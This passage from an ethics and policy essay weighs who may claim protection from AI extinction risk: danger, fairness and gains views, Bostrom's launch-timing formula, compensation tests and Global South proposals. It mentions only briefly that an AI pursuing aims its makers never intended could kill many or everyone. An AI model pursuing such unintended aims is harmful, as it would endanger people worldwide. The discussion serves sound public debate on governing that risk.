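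The view therefore has to count benefits in a restricted form, as an example from medicine shows. A surgeon operates on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, and the operation has a 1 percent chance of killing the patient. To save the same patient, another surgeon puts an unconscious stranger through a procedure with the same 1 percent chance of death. Neither person agreed, and the procedures are equally dangerous, yet only the stranger has been wronged, so the danger of the procedure alone cannot explain the wrong.

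The danger view can be defended if its supporters compare a person's overall danger with and without the act. The operation makes the patient much safer, while the procedure makes the stranger less safe. On this version, a benefit counts only if it makes a person safer, so faster paperwork doesn't count, but a new medicine does if it makes the accountant less likely to die. If AI produced medicines that reached Toronto but not Malawi, the farmer would be in more danger on balance than the accountant, and would have the stronger claim without any appeal to fairness.

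### The Faust parameter

Häggström accepts that no activity is perfectly safe. He would not object to GPT-5 if its chance of ending civilisation were 10<sup>-30</sup>, because he thinks he runs a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street. In Sarajevo in 1914, for example, a driver's wrong turn helped start a world war. A chance of one in a million is harder to dismiss because, with eight billion people alive, it amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

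He doesn't treat that figure as decisive, because philosophers disagree about how to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. He could also have counted everyone who might live in the future, in which case, on one conservative estimate, the same one-in-a-million chance would mean losing ten billion lives on average. He has some sympathy with this reasoning but considers it an impractical detour, since the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act.

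In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, introduces the "Faust parameter": the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He puts his own at perhaps as high as 2 percent. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the probability of extinction below which a person would not want to halt AI development.

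Aaronson explained in a later post that the 2 percent was a limit, though some readers had taken it for a forecast. He then gave a forecast that happened to be about the same. He thought the race to build generative AI had roughly a 2 percent chance of playing a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance of playing a central part in saving humanity. He therefore favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

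A Faust parameter is the risk one person would accept, and Aaronson's willingness to take a risk gives him no authority to accept it for anyone else. His reward also appeals much more to some people than to others. He hoped, among other things, that a future model might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A maize farmer could reasonably think that a proof was not worth a 2 percent chance of dying.

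Häggström says only that his own parameter is well below the present risk, which he judges to be at least 10 percent. He adds that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. Some people inside the companies have given similar estimates. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 percent in 2023. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. These are personal judgements, and Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. But anyone who accepted both Hubinger's estimate and Aaronson's limit would have to conclude that the companies are taking at least five times the acceptable risk.

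Häggström also warns against applying the limit to one model at a time. If 2 percent is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, and for each new version of Claude or Gemini. The chance that at least one of *n* such releases ends in catastrophe is then 1 − 0.98<sup>n</sup>, which is 18 percent for ten releases and more than half for 35.

The formula assumes that the risk from each release is independent. The total would be lower if the risks overlapped, for instance if all models shared a flaw that might or might not prove fatal. Even so, the limit makes sense only for the whole series of releases. To keep the total at 2 percent over 35 independent releases, each could carry a risk of at most about one in 1,700. The companies would also have to share the 2 percent limit, because any of their models could kill the farmer.

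### Asking eight billion people

The taxi driver asked the passengers, whereas in Häggström's account Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives may be at stake. One remedy would be to require informed consent, as in medicine, where a doctor must explain the risks and the patient can refuse. But a patient's refusal stops only that patient's treatment. A company cannot exempt an objector from the risk of a model that might kill everyone, so requiring individual consent would give each person a veto over its release, and among eight billion people someone would be sure to use it.

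Häggström thinks that such vetoes would have halted the technological progress that made much of the world rich. He also cites Hansson's view that anything weaker should not be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. He concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit projects on this scale.

He proposes collective consent instead. He argues that even a successful AI programme would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, so it would be unjust to proceed without a clear democratic decision. That decision would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters understood the subject. In August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

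Those conditions would still leave out most of the people at risk. The leading companies are mainly in the United States, where neither the farmer nor the accountant can vote. An American election could authorise a risk to the engineer in California, but not to people in Malawi or Canada. Häggström wants American regulation first and binding international agreements soon afterwards, which would partly solve this.

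Democracies let a majority tax a minority, but they usually protect some rights from majorities, and the right to life is the most obvious candidate. If 60 percent of humanity voted to accept a 5 percent chance of extinction, the other 40 percent could reasonably object that this should not be decided by a vote. A worldwide vote would be a much better basis for proceeding than a company's private decision, but it would fall short of the permission that the taxi driver sought.

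Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025, is unsure what kind of public support an otherwise safe technology should need beyond ordinary democratic decisions. In the discussion of his *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (2025), a reader asked why he had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and there was "strong public buy-in". Carlsmith's uncertainty made him hesitate over the second condition. Someone who held the danger view strictly would share that hesitation, because a technology that endangered nobody would give nobody this kind of claim. Häggström's remarks about the labour market suggest the opposite, since he thinks the public should decide even if all goes well.

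### Insiders and critics

Some people inside the companies admit that nobody authorised them. Fortune (2025) reports that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and gave this as a reason for regulation.

Carlsmith, speaking only for himself, went further. He wrote that the technology had at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's entire future, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk "on every living human", and that the benefits did not currently justify it. He still took a job at Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude.

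In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him accusing both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

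Outside critics also object to who is deciding. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) attacks the influence of utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, at AI companies. It argues that some of them might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of a vast number of happy AIs, and that a small group should not gamble with civilisation on values most of the public rejects. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why society gives "ruthless private companies" such power over the human future.

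Coxon speaks of "our lives" and Carlsmith of every living human. Neither suggests that customers have less to complain about than other people. This is only weak evidence for the danger view, because someone warning the whole world has no reason to distinguish customers from everyone else.

Some people ask who gave OpenAI the right to release its models. Aaronson replies that nobody authorised earlier entrepreneurs to unleash the printing press, electric power or cars either, and that people who now want to take AI away from its users also need to explain what gives them the right. This is a good answer to a complaint about disruption but a weaker one to a complaint about extinction, because the makers of cars and printing presses did not believe their products had a sizeable chance of killing everyone.

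A company might also say that the danger would be the same without it, because a rival would build the same model. Anyone who thinks only danger matters has to take this seriously, since a claim to safety seems empty if honouring it would make nobody safer. But every company in the race could say the same, and then none would have to answer for the danger they created together. Häggström lists this reasoning among the likely motives of company leaders. He thinks it helps explain their behaviour but doesn't excuse it, and compares it to cheating whenever others might cheat.

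### Free accounts

The strongest objection to the unfairness view is that it would let companies buy people off. Suppose a company learns that its next model has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. It could spend a billion dollars making the model safer, or it could give a free account to everyone who has never used AI. If missing out on the benefits strengthens the farmer's claim, the company can cheaply weaken that claim with a free account instead of making the model safer. The farmer's claim would then be no stronger than the accountant's, even though the farmer would be in as much danger as before.

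Defenders of the unfairness view can answer that fairness requires more than a token benefit. Hansson asks for a system that gives the exposed a fair share of its advantages, and a chatbot that the farmer may never need is not a fair share of an industry worth trillions of dollars. Steigleder's condition is harder to meet, since the company would have to leave the farmer better protected overall, which would take much more than a free account.

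That reply deals with small gifts but not with generous ones, such as the doubled harvest, which would leave the model just as dangerous. A defender might say this is acceptable because people take dangerous jobs for good pay. But those workers can avoid the danger by turning down the job, while the farmer would still be in danger after refusing the gift.

The unfairness view is easier to defend if its supporters separate the claim to safety, which a gift cannot weaken, from the claim to something in return for the danger, which a large enough gift can settle. The objection then fails, because the free account does not affect the claim to safety. But the objection does defeat the stronger version of the view, which holds that a company should put people without benefits first when deciding whom to protect.

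Danger seems to create a claim to some return, separate from anything rich companies may owe poor people, and a supporter of the danger view has good reason to accept this. Imagine a company that earns a fortune from a perfectly safe chess program. Its owners may have the duties that all rich people have, but it would be strange for the farmer to demand a share of the profits just because the program was never on sale in rural Malawi. If the program had a small chance of killing the farmer, the demand would no longer be strange.

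### Equal safety, unequal compensation

The danger view loses very little by accepting that benefits can affect claims to compensation, since people in equal danger can still have equal claims to protection. Two villages below a dam might be equally likely to be flooded if it breaks, though only one has electricity, which it gets from the dam. An engineer who finds a crack should repair it with the same urgency for both villages, regardless of which has electricity. But if the dam's owner shares out an annual payment for living with the risk, the village without electricity has the stronger claim, because the other already benefits from the dam.

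Steigleder reaches a similar result for risks that a society has good reason to run. He argues that society should act as an insurer and help those whom the risks harm. People who gain more from the risky practices should contribute more, and people who bear more of the risk should be helped first. The farmer and the accountant are equally exposed, so if they survived a disaster they would have an equal claim to help, but the accountant should pay more into the insurance fund beforehand.

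## The view that the people now left out have the most to gain

People who hold the gains view object to describing the farmer only as a possible victim. The farmer could die in an AI catastrophe, but could also die of an infection that a hospital in Toronto would cure, or lose a year's food to drought. If advanced AI brought cheap medicine and better harvests, it would change the farmer's life far more than the accountant's. Slowing AI down to protect the farmer may therefore harm the farmer by delaying these benefits.

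### Everyone dies anyway

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that everyone now alive will die even if humanity survives. He thinks only artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, could plausibly prevent this. He thinks some effort on safety makes sense even on selfish grounds, but he would accept a substantial risk of extinction rather than stop AI altogether. He writes that extinction is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen".

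Decker adds that endangering others is not enough reason to reject AI, since driving to work endangers them too. This is the problem of paralysis again, and Steigleder's answer to it still holds, because a company that puts the chance of catastrophe at several percent does not control the danger the way an attentive driver does.

A bigger difficulty is that it matters when people die. An extinction next year might take sixty years of life from a three-year-old in the farmer's village and five from an eighty-year-old neighbour. Decker holds that the dead are completely indifferent to being dead. If so, immortality is valuable only for the extra years of living it brings, and an early extinction takes years like these away. A reader commented under the post that if only people now alive count, reshuffling their deaths is "a really big deal". Decker's argument does support the narrower conclusion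 that someone who will die soon anyway has less to lose from a gamble on AI.

### How long different people should want to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about human extinction, has turned this view into a calculation. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom counts such deaths against waiting. He considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

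In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch of superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On those figures, launching immediately would raise average life expectancy unless the chance of extinction were above 97 percent.

Bostrom then considers when to launch. While people wait, safety research reduces the danger, but some of them die of ordinary causes. The wait that gives a person the longest expected life is

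wait in years = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

where *p* is the chance of extinction from a launch today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the person's yearly risks of dying before and after a successful launch. If the figure in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait.

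Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent today and safety work removes a twentieth of the remaining danger each year. Someone with 40 years left does best to wait about nine years, when the chance will have fallen to 32 percent. The best wait is about 15 years for someone with 60 years left, and zero for someone with ten years left.

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should, other things being equal, prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. Poor people have less to lose because their present lives are harder, and on average they die sooner. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Because poor countries have younger populations, the gap is smaller when he compares the years that people of all ages have left, but it does not close. He also argues that a prioritarian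 planner, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, would probably launch sooner still.

But among individuals, age can matter more than poverty. The retired engineer in California may have 15 years left to live, while a 30-year-old farmer in Malawi may have 40. On the same assumptions, the farmer should want to wait nine years for the launch, while the engineer, who owns shares in the company, should want it today.

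Bostrom's more elaborate models account for a better quality of life after the launch, impatience and a dislike of risk. In many of them, the best course is to move fast until the technology exists and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the real system to study. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

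In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom mostly ignores what people actually want and says nothing about their consent. He would require the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also suspects that the restriction to people now alive works as a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown the conclusion when challenged. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he would not argue that this perspective is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible and complicated view. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it also means the calculation cannot settle what the farmer should accept.

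### How gains could reach Malawi

Bostrom does not explain how a poor country would share in the benefits. Karthik Tadepalli, who was a development economist before he moved into AI safety, discusses several routes in *Six takes on AI and global development* (2026), but warns that his opinions on the subject are worth very little.

India, and to a lesser extent the Philippines, grew partly by selling services such as call centres and back-office legal work to rich countries. Tadepalli calls that kind of growth "dead". He also thinks people overrated it, because other countries might never have managed to copy India. The economist Dani Rodrik recommends services for the home market instead, such as transport and shops. Tadepalli doubts that these can grow far without manufacturing, since lorries need goods to carry.

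Tadepalli is most hopeful about machines. After AI has transformed the economy, much of the knowledge needed to produce things will be built into equipment such as self-driving tractors, crop-spraying drones and warehouse robots, so a country that imports the equipment also imports the knowledge. Tractors can be shipped in weeks, while education takes many years to produce benefits. But the equipment is expensive, and governments would have to borrow abroad or draw on their own citizens' savings, as East Asian governments did when they kept the interest paid to savers very low. Borrowing may also become harder, because heavy investment in AI is likely to raise interest rates worldwide. Tadepalli fears that this could push the most indebted governments into default well before they receive any equipment.

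Even if the machines come, the farmer may not benefit from them. Textile factories employed many people, so much of the new income reached workers as wages, whereas the income from self-driving tractors would go to their owner. If a company used them on the large estates near the farmer's village, Malawi's output would rise, but the farmer might lose the day wages those estates used to pay. For the farmer to benefit, the government would have to tax the company and share out the money. Tadepalli is fairly confident that the United States would do something like this, but less confident about developing countries, where governments that no longer need people's labour may lose their reason to look after them.

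Tadepalli's best example of how AI could help the farmer is better seed. Agricultural research is concentrated in the United States and on American crops, because studying what farmers grow in poorer places seldom repays the cost. AI could change that by making it cheaper to breed and test new varieties. Better maize seed would help the farmer even without an internet connection or a model that understands Chichewa. Tadepalli expects most of AI's long-run effect to come from such products, which people may not associate with AI.

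### The best and worst paths

*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) describes what might happen to the Global South, the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, if AI took over much of science, economic planning and administration. On the best path, expert medical advice, teaching and planning become cheap everywhere, AI helps to make governments less corrupt, and it no longer matters where a person is born. On the worst path, the world economy needs people in poor regions neither as workers nor as customers, and outsiders extract their minerals and use their land with hardly any local labour. Colonial rulers were brutal but still depended on the people they exploited, whereas on this path nobody would depend on the people of these regions.

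Lechuga López and Lara think the most plausible outcome is a middle path in which today's inequalities slowly deepen. They hypothesise that AI systems, as they come to decide on loans, insurance, contracts and aid, will favour people whose identity, transactions and output they can check. A farmer who sells maize for cash, for example, leaves few records, so a lender's system refuses a loan. The farmer then does less business and leaves even fewer records, which makes the next refusal more likely. This happens even though nobody has replaced the farmer and the maize is as useful as ever. Wealthy people in the same country stay connected, so average income could rise while the farmer's falls.

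The argument is illustrated with maps of income, corruption and population, but its mechanism is untested and remains a conjecture. The mechanism is also more worrying for some benefits than others. A missing credit history can keep a farmer from borrowing for a drone, but it does not stop a seed from growing or a pill from working.

### From "could gain" to "will gain"

Bostrom mentions that citizens of the country that leads AI development might benefit more than other people, but he leaves this outside the scope of his paper, even though his conclusion about the poor depends on it. The table shows how long it is best to wait, for someone with 40 years left to live, if the benefits arrive late, only in part or not at all. It uses his formula and the same assumptions as before, a 50 percent chance of extinction that safety work reduces by a twentieth each year.

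| What a successful launch brings this person | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Treatment that extends life to about 1,400 years, at once | 9 years |
| The same treatment, ten years late | 9 years |
| A one-in-ten chance of ever receiving it | 13 years |
| Treatment that adds only 20 years of life | 30 years |
| Nothing | never launch |

A ten-year delay in getting the treatment would matter little to most people with 40 years left, because they would survive it and then live for centuries. Even a small chance of getting the treatment would add many years to their life expectancy. Anyone who thinks 1,400 years of life is worth much less than 35 times as much as 40 years will distrust this result, and Bostrom finds that it is best to wait longer if each additional year is worth less than the one before. But someone who would receive nothing has no reason to accept any risk of extinction, however long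 the wait.

The comparison with heart surgery fails for the same reason. Farmers resemble the patient only if they will receive the treatment. Otherwise they are closer to the stranger in the surgeon example, whom the doctor endangers to save somebody else.

### Payments that nobody makes

A defender of the gains view might answer that AI will create so much wealth that the winners could easily compensate everyone who loses. This answer relies on what economists call hypothetical compensation, which means that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do so. Compensation is actual when the winners pay the losers, so that nobody ends up worse off.

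Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* traces the idea to two 1939 papers by the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. Kaldor thought economists could recommend the repeal if the gains were large enough to cover the landowners' losses, and that whether to compensate them was a political question. By the same test, Econlib explains, a dam that floods valley farms is a good thing if the townspeople gain enough from its electricity to pay for it, compensate the farmers and have something left over.

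The test also has a logical flaw. Feldman explains that in 1941 Tibor Scitovsky constructed a case in which the test approves a change and then approves reversing it.

But the moral objection matters more to the farmer. The economist Amartya Sen, in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), calls compensation tests "either redundant or unconvincing". The test is redundant if the winners do pay, because the losers are then no worse off and we can judge the result without it. If the winners don't pay, it is hard to see why the change counts as an improvement for society. Sen imagines them saying, "Don't worry, my dear loser, we can compensate you fully", with no intention of doing so. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) show that the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, whom some people credit with inventing the test, similarly argued in 1894 that compensation should count in economic policy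 only if it is carried out.

Economists have relied on the possibility of payment before. *Harming Irreparably*, a paper critical of the test, describes it as a main argument for opening markets around the world, a policy that often hurt the most vulnerable.

Suppose AI makes its investors a trillion dollars richer and costs the farmer's district $10 million in lost wages. The investors could repay the district with 0.001 percent of their gains. If they never do, the district is still $10 million poorer, and their failure is harder to excuse because they could so easily have paid. The farmer could cite Hansson's rule that nobody may trade real risks for hypothetical benefits.

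Tadepalli's seed example is different because better maize would be a real benefit, though farmers may never plant it. Supporters of the gains view have a much stronger argument when they predict benefits like this than when they point to the size of the winners' gains.

### Late but widely

Their best evidence is that useful inventions tend to spread. Tadepalli notes that rich countries invented electricity, computers, smartphones and the internet, all of which have since spread around the world. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) cites research on 25 technologies in 139 countries. Poor countries got the internet roughly six years after rich ones, and mobile phones and personal computers six to eight years after. These delays have been shrinking.

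The same research shows a widening gap in how intensively countries use a technology once it arrives. Coefficient Giving therefore assumes a ten-year lag for AI that does productive work, as distinct from chatbots. It attributes the lag partly to wages, using the example of a robot that does one person's job for $50,000 a year. An employer in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, would save $15,000 by using the robot. An employer in Lilongwe, Malawi's capital, where the worker costs $2,000, would lose $48,000, and would save money only if the robot's price fell below $2,000.

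Coefficient Giving estimates that if AI automated nearly all work in the leading economies within 15 years, average income in developing countries after 25 years would be about a fifth of what it would have been if they had not lagged behind. Everyone still eventually gains enormously in the model, and the loss is relative to an even better outcome. But the model cannot show that poor countries will gain, because it assumes that they follow the same path as the leaders some years later. Coefficient Giving admits that this assumption is probably too optimistic. It quotes the researcher Rasmus Andersen, who points out that many countries have never completed earlier industrial revolutions. In 1800 Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's, and it is now about 25 times.

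Economists disagree about how much poorer countries will gain from AI. UNDP's *The Macroeconomic Consequences of AI* (2025) reports hopes that AI and other digital technologies could add two to four percentage points a year to growth in emerging and developing economies. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, in *AI and the global productivity divide*, warn that low-income countries may benefit less because they have few of the knowledge-intensive services where most of the gains arise. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, argue that catching up depends less on access to AI than on the capacity to use new knowledge, and that a technology can spread widely without closing the productivity gap.

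Medicines may spread more fully than robots because taking a pill requires little capital, but delays can still be deadly. In 1996 combination treatment for HIV began to greatly improve survival in rich countries, at a cost of more than $10,000 a year. Few Africans could get it until the following decade, when generic manufacturers cut the price and foreign donors paid for it. By 2020, with the help of a great deal of campaigning and public money, most Africans with HIV were receiving treatment, but millions had died while they waited.

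### What would decide it

Figures on chatbot access would do very little to settle the question. The Coefficient Giving article mentions a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time, partly for advice on trading cryptocurrency. Evidence of larger harvests or fewer deaths among people like the farmer would be much more convincing, especially from households without bank accounts or formal records. National averages could rise even if Lechuga López and Lara are right. If AI-designed seeds and medicines reached poor households within a few years of reaching rich ones, the case that the people now left out have the most to gain would look strong. If they stayed expensive, or if companies kept neglecting tropical crops and diseases, the farmer would have good reason to doubt the promise.

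It also matters whether the farmer's benefits require the most dangerous systems. Improved maize may need only existing models, in which case the farmer would lose little from a pause on building more powerful ones. Bostrom accepts a version of this point. He thinks it might make sense to postpone the launch of superintelligence for as long as 50 years if people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90 percent without it. But if only superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill people in Malawi, delay would be as harmful as the gains view implies.

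Some obstacles may remain even with new inventions. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* separates geographic constraints on poor countries, such as disease, heat and poor soils, from those that come from government and trade. New seeds and medicines could ease the geographic constraints but would do much less about a government that takes the proceeds of a good harvest.

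Decker and Häggström differ on what people in the farmer's position want, and neither cites a survey. Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström expects that the average person would answer with an expletive if asked to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000.

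## What researchers and advocates in the Global South ask for

Researchers, officials and campaigners from the Global South disagree with each other about as much as Decker and Häggström do. Some want protection from catastrophe, some want AI to arrive sooner, and several want both. They are not a representative sample of Southern opinion, because most are academics or work for advocacy groups, and Cecil Abungu, of the University of Cambridge and the ILINA Program, an African research group, helped write three of the main papers.

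### Catastrophe in countries that did not build the AI

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that the poverty, war and weak courts that leave governments little attention for AI are the reason they should pay attention to it. They expect highly capable AI, meaning systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, to harm poorer countries in six ways. Automation could wipe out the advantage of cheap labour. Wars could kill more people, dictators could watch their citizens more cheaply, and AI models could manipulate people or spread Western values at the expense of local ones. A system that pursued aims its makers never intended could kill a great many people, or everyone.

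In several of these cases, someone else owns the AI that hurts the farmer. Abungu and colleagues mention Sudan, where critics have accused Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates of supplying drones and other weapons to the warring sides. Armies could get AI weapons the same way in a country where few people have ever used a chatbot.

They call mass death in the Global South "particularly unjust" when it comes from technology that mainly benefits rich countries. They state this unfairness view in one sentence and don't defend it further. Most of their case depends on vulnerability, so a supporter of the danger view could accept it. When they discuss extinction, they appeal to the care for future generations in the traditions of many Southern communities and no longer mention benefits.

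Some researchers and advocates in the Global South doubt that national laws would help much. If Malawi banned a dangerous model, people could still reach it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and the computers running it would probably be abroad. More importantly, even a ban that worked perfectly would not protect Malawi from a catastrophe that began in California. These researchers and advocates therefore want Southern governments to appoint experts specifically on highly capable AI and to seek influence, not payment, by forming coalitions that press the leading companies and Western governments while the systems are still under development.

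In the white paper *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and 23 colleagues (2025) take a wider view of safety. They separate immediate risks from remote, possibly catastrophic ones, but nearly all their examples are immediate, such as deepfakes during Ethiopia's Tigray war and mobile-money scams in Ghana. Their discussion of loss of control is about insurgents hijacking AI-enabled weapons, not AI escaping its makers.

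Segun and colleagues found very little AI safety work in Africa. Of 41 African countries in an index with data up to late 2023, only 11 showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Africa also has less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers, so African researchers can hardly test frontier models. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute with enough computing power to test these models. They also want a yearly African Union forum, where the 55 member states would bargain as a bloc with technology companies over terms and safeguards.

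### Countries that are not bystanders

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that some Southern countries could affect whether a catastrophe happens. Their four claims concern training sites, labour, open models and treaties. They count Singapore as part of the Global South. Much of their evidence on AI capacity comes from Singapore and India, which are poor guides to capacity in Malawi.

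Companies might train highly capable AI in a country like India, whose government could then demand reports on large training runs and inspect the data centres. In 2023 India had 18 national supercomputers, and Amazon and Microsoft each planned more than a gigawatt of data centres there over ten years. Abungu and colleagues set 10 megawatts as the minimum for a site that could train the best models. The largest AI sites now draw hundreds of megawatts, and many sites that were large enough in 2023 no longer are. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions of Southern campaign groups, also say in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) that American and Chinese companies control more than 90 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. But Microsoft still has to obey Indian law at its sites in India. Hardly any country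 other than India, and perhaps a few others with very large sites, could use these powers.

AI companies also depend on workers in the Global South. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to give more of the kind people prefer. OpenAI hired Sama to label data, and Sama reportedly paid workers in Kenya $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments could raise wages and taxes in this industry, which would make highly capable AI more expensive to build. They concede that rich companies might pay the extra cost. That now seems likely, and companies also use AI models to give some of the feedback.

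A worse flaw in the proposal is that higher wages would make human feedback more expensive, so a company might use less of it, and feedback is one of the main ways of making a model behave well. Higher wages would still be good for the workers, whom the two coalitions call essential to training. In Clarkson's terms, the workers are voluntary stakeholders, unlike the farmer.

The claim about open models is stronger today than it was in 2023. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download the model and alter it. A technique called QLoRA cut the memory needed to adapt a model with 65 billion parameters from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on one processor. Abungu and colleagues expected companies such as Meta to keep publishing powerful models. Chinese companies now publish the best ones, some months behind the leading closed models.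 Somebody in Lagos could therefore strip the safeguards from a strong model as easily as somebody in Ohio, so Southern governments have no special power over this danger. Abungu and colleagues want people who adapt the most advanced models to assess the risks and report them to a government agency. They admit that most Southern countries lack agencies strong enough to enforce this.

The claim about treaties has held up best. In 2001, while HIV was killing large numbers of people in southern Africa, African countries and their allies persuaded the World Trade Organization to declare that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. A 2003 decision let countries without drug factories import generic medicines made under exceptions to those rules. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India led the push for common but differentiated responsibilities, the principle that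 rich countries should take on heavier duties.

In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the two coalitions asked it to apply the same principle to AI. Afterwards they joined three others in recommending improvements for later rounds in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The Dialogue gives Southern countries a place to argue their case, but it is not binding, and governments can take part without changing what companies do.

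### Harms that have already arrived

Some critics think that discussion of AI catastrophe draws attention away from the people it is meant to protect. In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an early 2020s essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, Singh and Vale argue that danger depends on how vulnerable and exposed people are as well as on the hazard itself, so a shock that a rich country could absorb might destroy a poor community. They cite autonomous weapons in Libya, chatbots replacing call-centre workers in the Philippines, and the electronic waste that rich countries send abroad.

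Singh and Vale also use one of Bostrom's ideas to challenge the usual way of discussing existential risk. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity reaches technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed way. They argue that a future with a perfectly obedient superintelligence, ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable people should count too.

They go too far when they call present harms equal to those that writers on existential risk predict. They give no figures for this, and losing a call-centre job, however ruinous, is not comparable to everyone's death. Their point about vulnerability also suggests that poor countries have more reason than rich ones to fear a pandemic or war that AI made worse. Their complaint about attention is more convincing. Money and researchers are limited, and a company that spent its whole safety budget on preventing extinction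 would do nothing for a dissident whom the police track with facial recognition. But the two concerns are compatible, as the African white paper shows.

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) object to the safety rules themselves, arguing that American policy has mistaken the computing power used to train a model for a measure of its danger. Both work at the University of California, Berkeley, so they are arguing on behalf of the Global South from outside it. A presidential order of 2023 singled out models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That many operations would take 10,000 processors nearly four months if each performed 10<sup>15</sup> a second. In January 2025 a further rule sorted countries into tiers and capped the advanced chips that many of them could buy. The government announced within four months that it would withdraw the rule.

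Such rules miss many military and surveillance systems. The Ukrainian army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on devices with a fraction of a leading chip's power. The surveillance systems that companies sell to governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America are not language models. Meanwhile, Gupta and Reddie argue, poorer countries cannot build their own AI and have to rent it from companies in the North, which they call "enforced technological underdevelopment".

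This criticism fits caps on chips better than it fits thresholds for training. No laboratory in Malawi comes near 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a threshold at that level would have almost no direct effect on Malawi and would bind only the companies that endanger the farmer. A cap on chips could stop Brazil from training a large model of its own. Gupta and Reddie are also mainly concerned with weapons. Computing power may be a better guide to the risk that people will lose control of the most capable general models, though still a rough one, because Chinese firms such as DeepSeek have trained very strong models on the weaker chips that American rules allowed them to buy.

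### Development first

The two coalitions behind the July 2026 statement say they comprise 45 and 26 civil society organisations, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). They say communities in the South supply the labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI but lack the power to shape it or benefit from it. They want the UN Dialogue to end this extraction, hold companies to account, share the value of data fairly and invest in public computing power. The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, if applied to AI, would presumably put the strictest duties on the United States and China and leave Malawi more room to develop AI.

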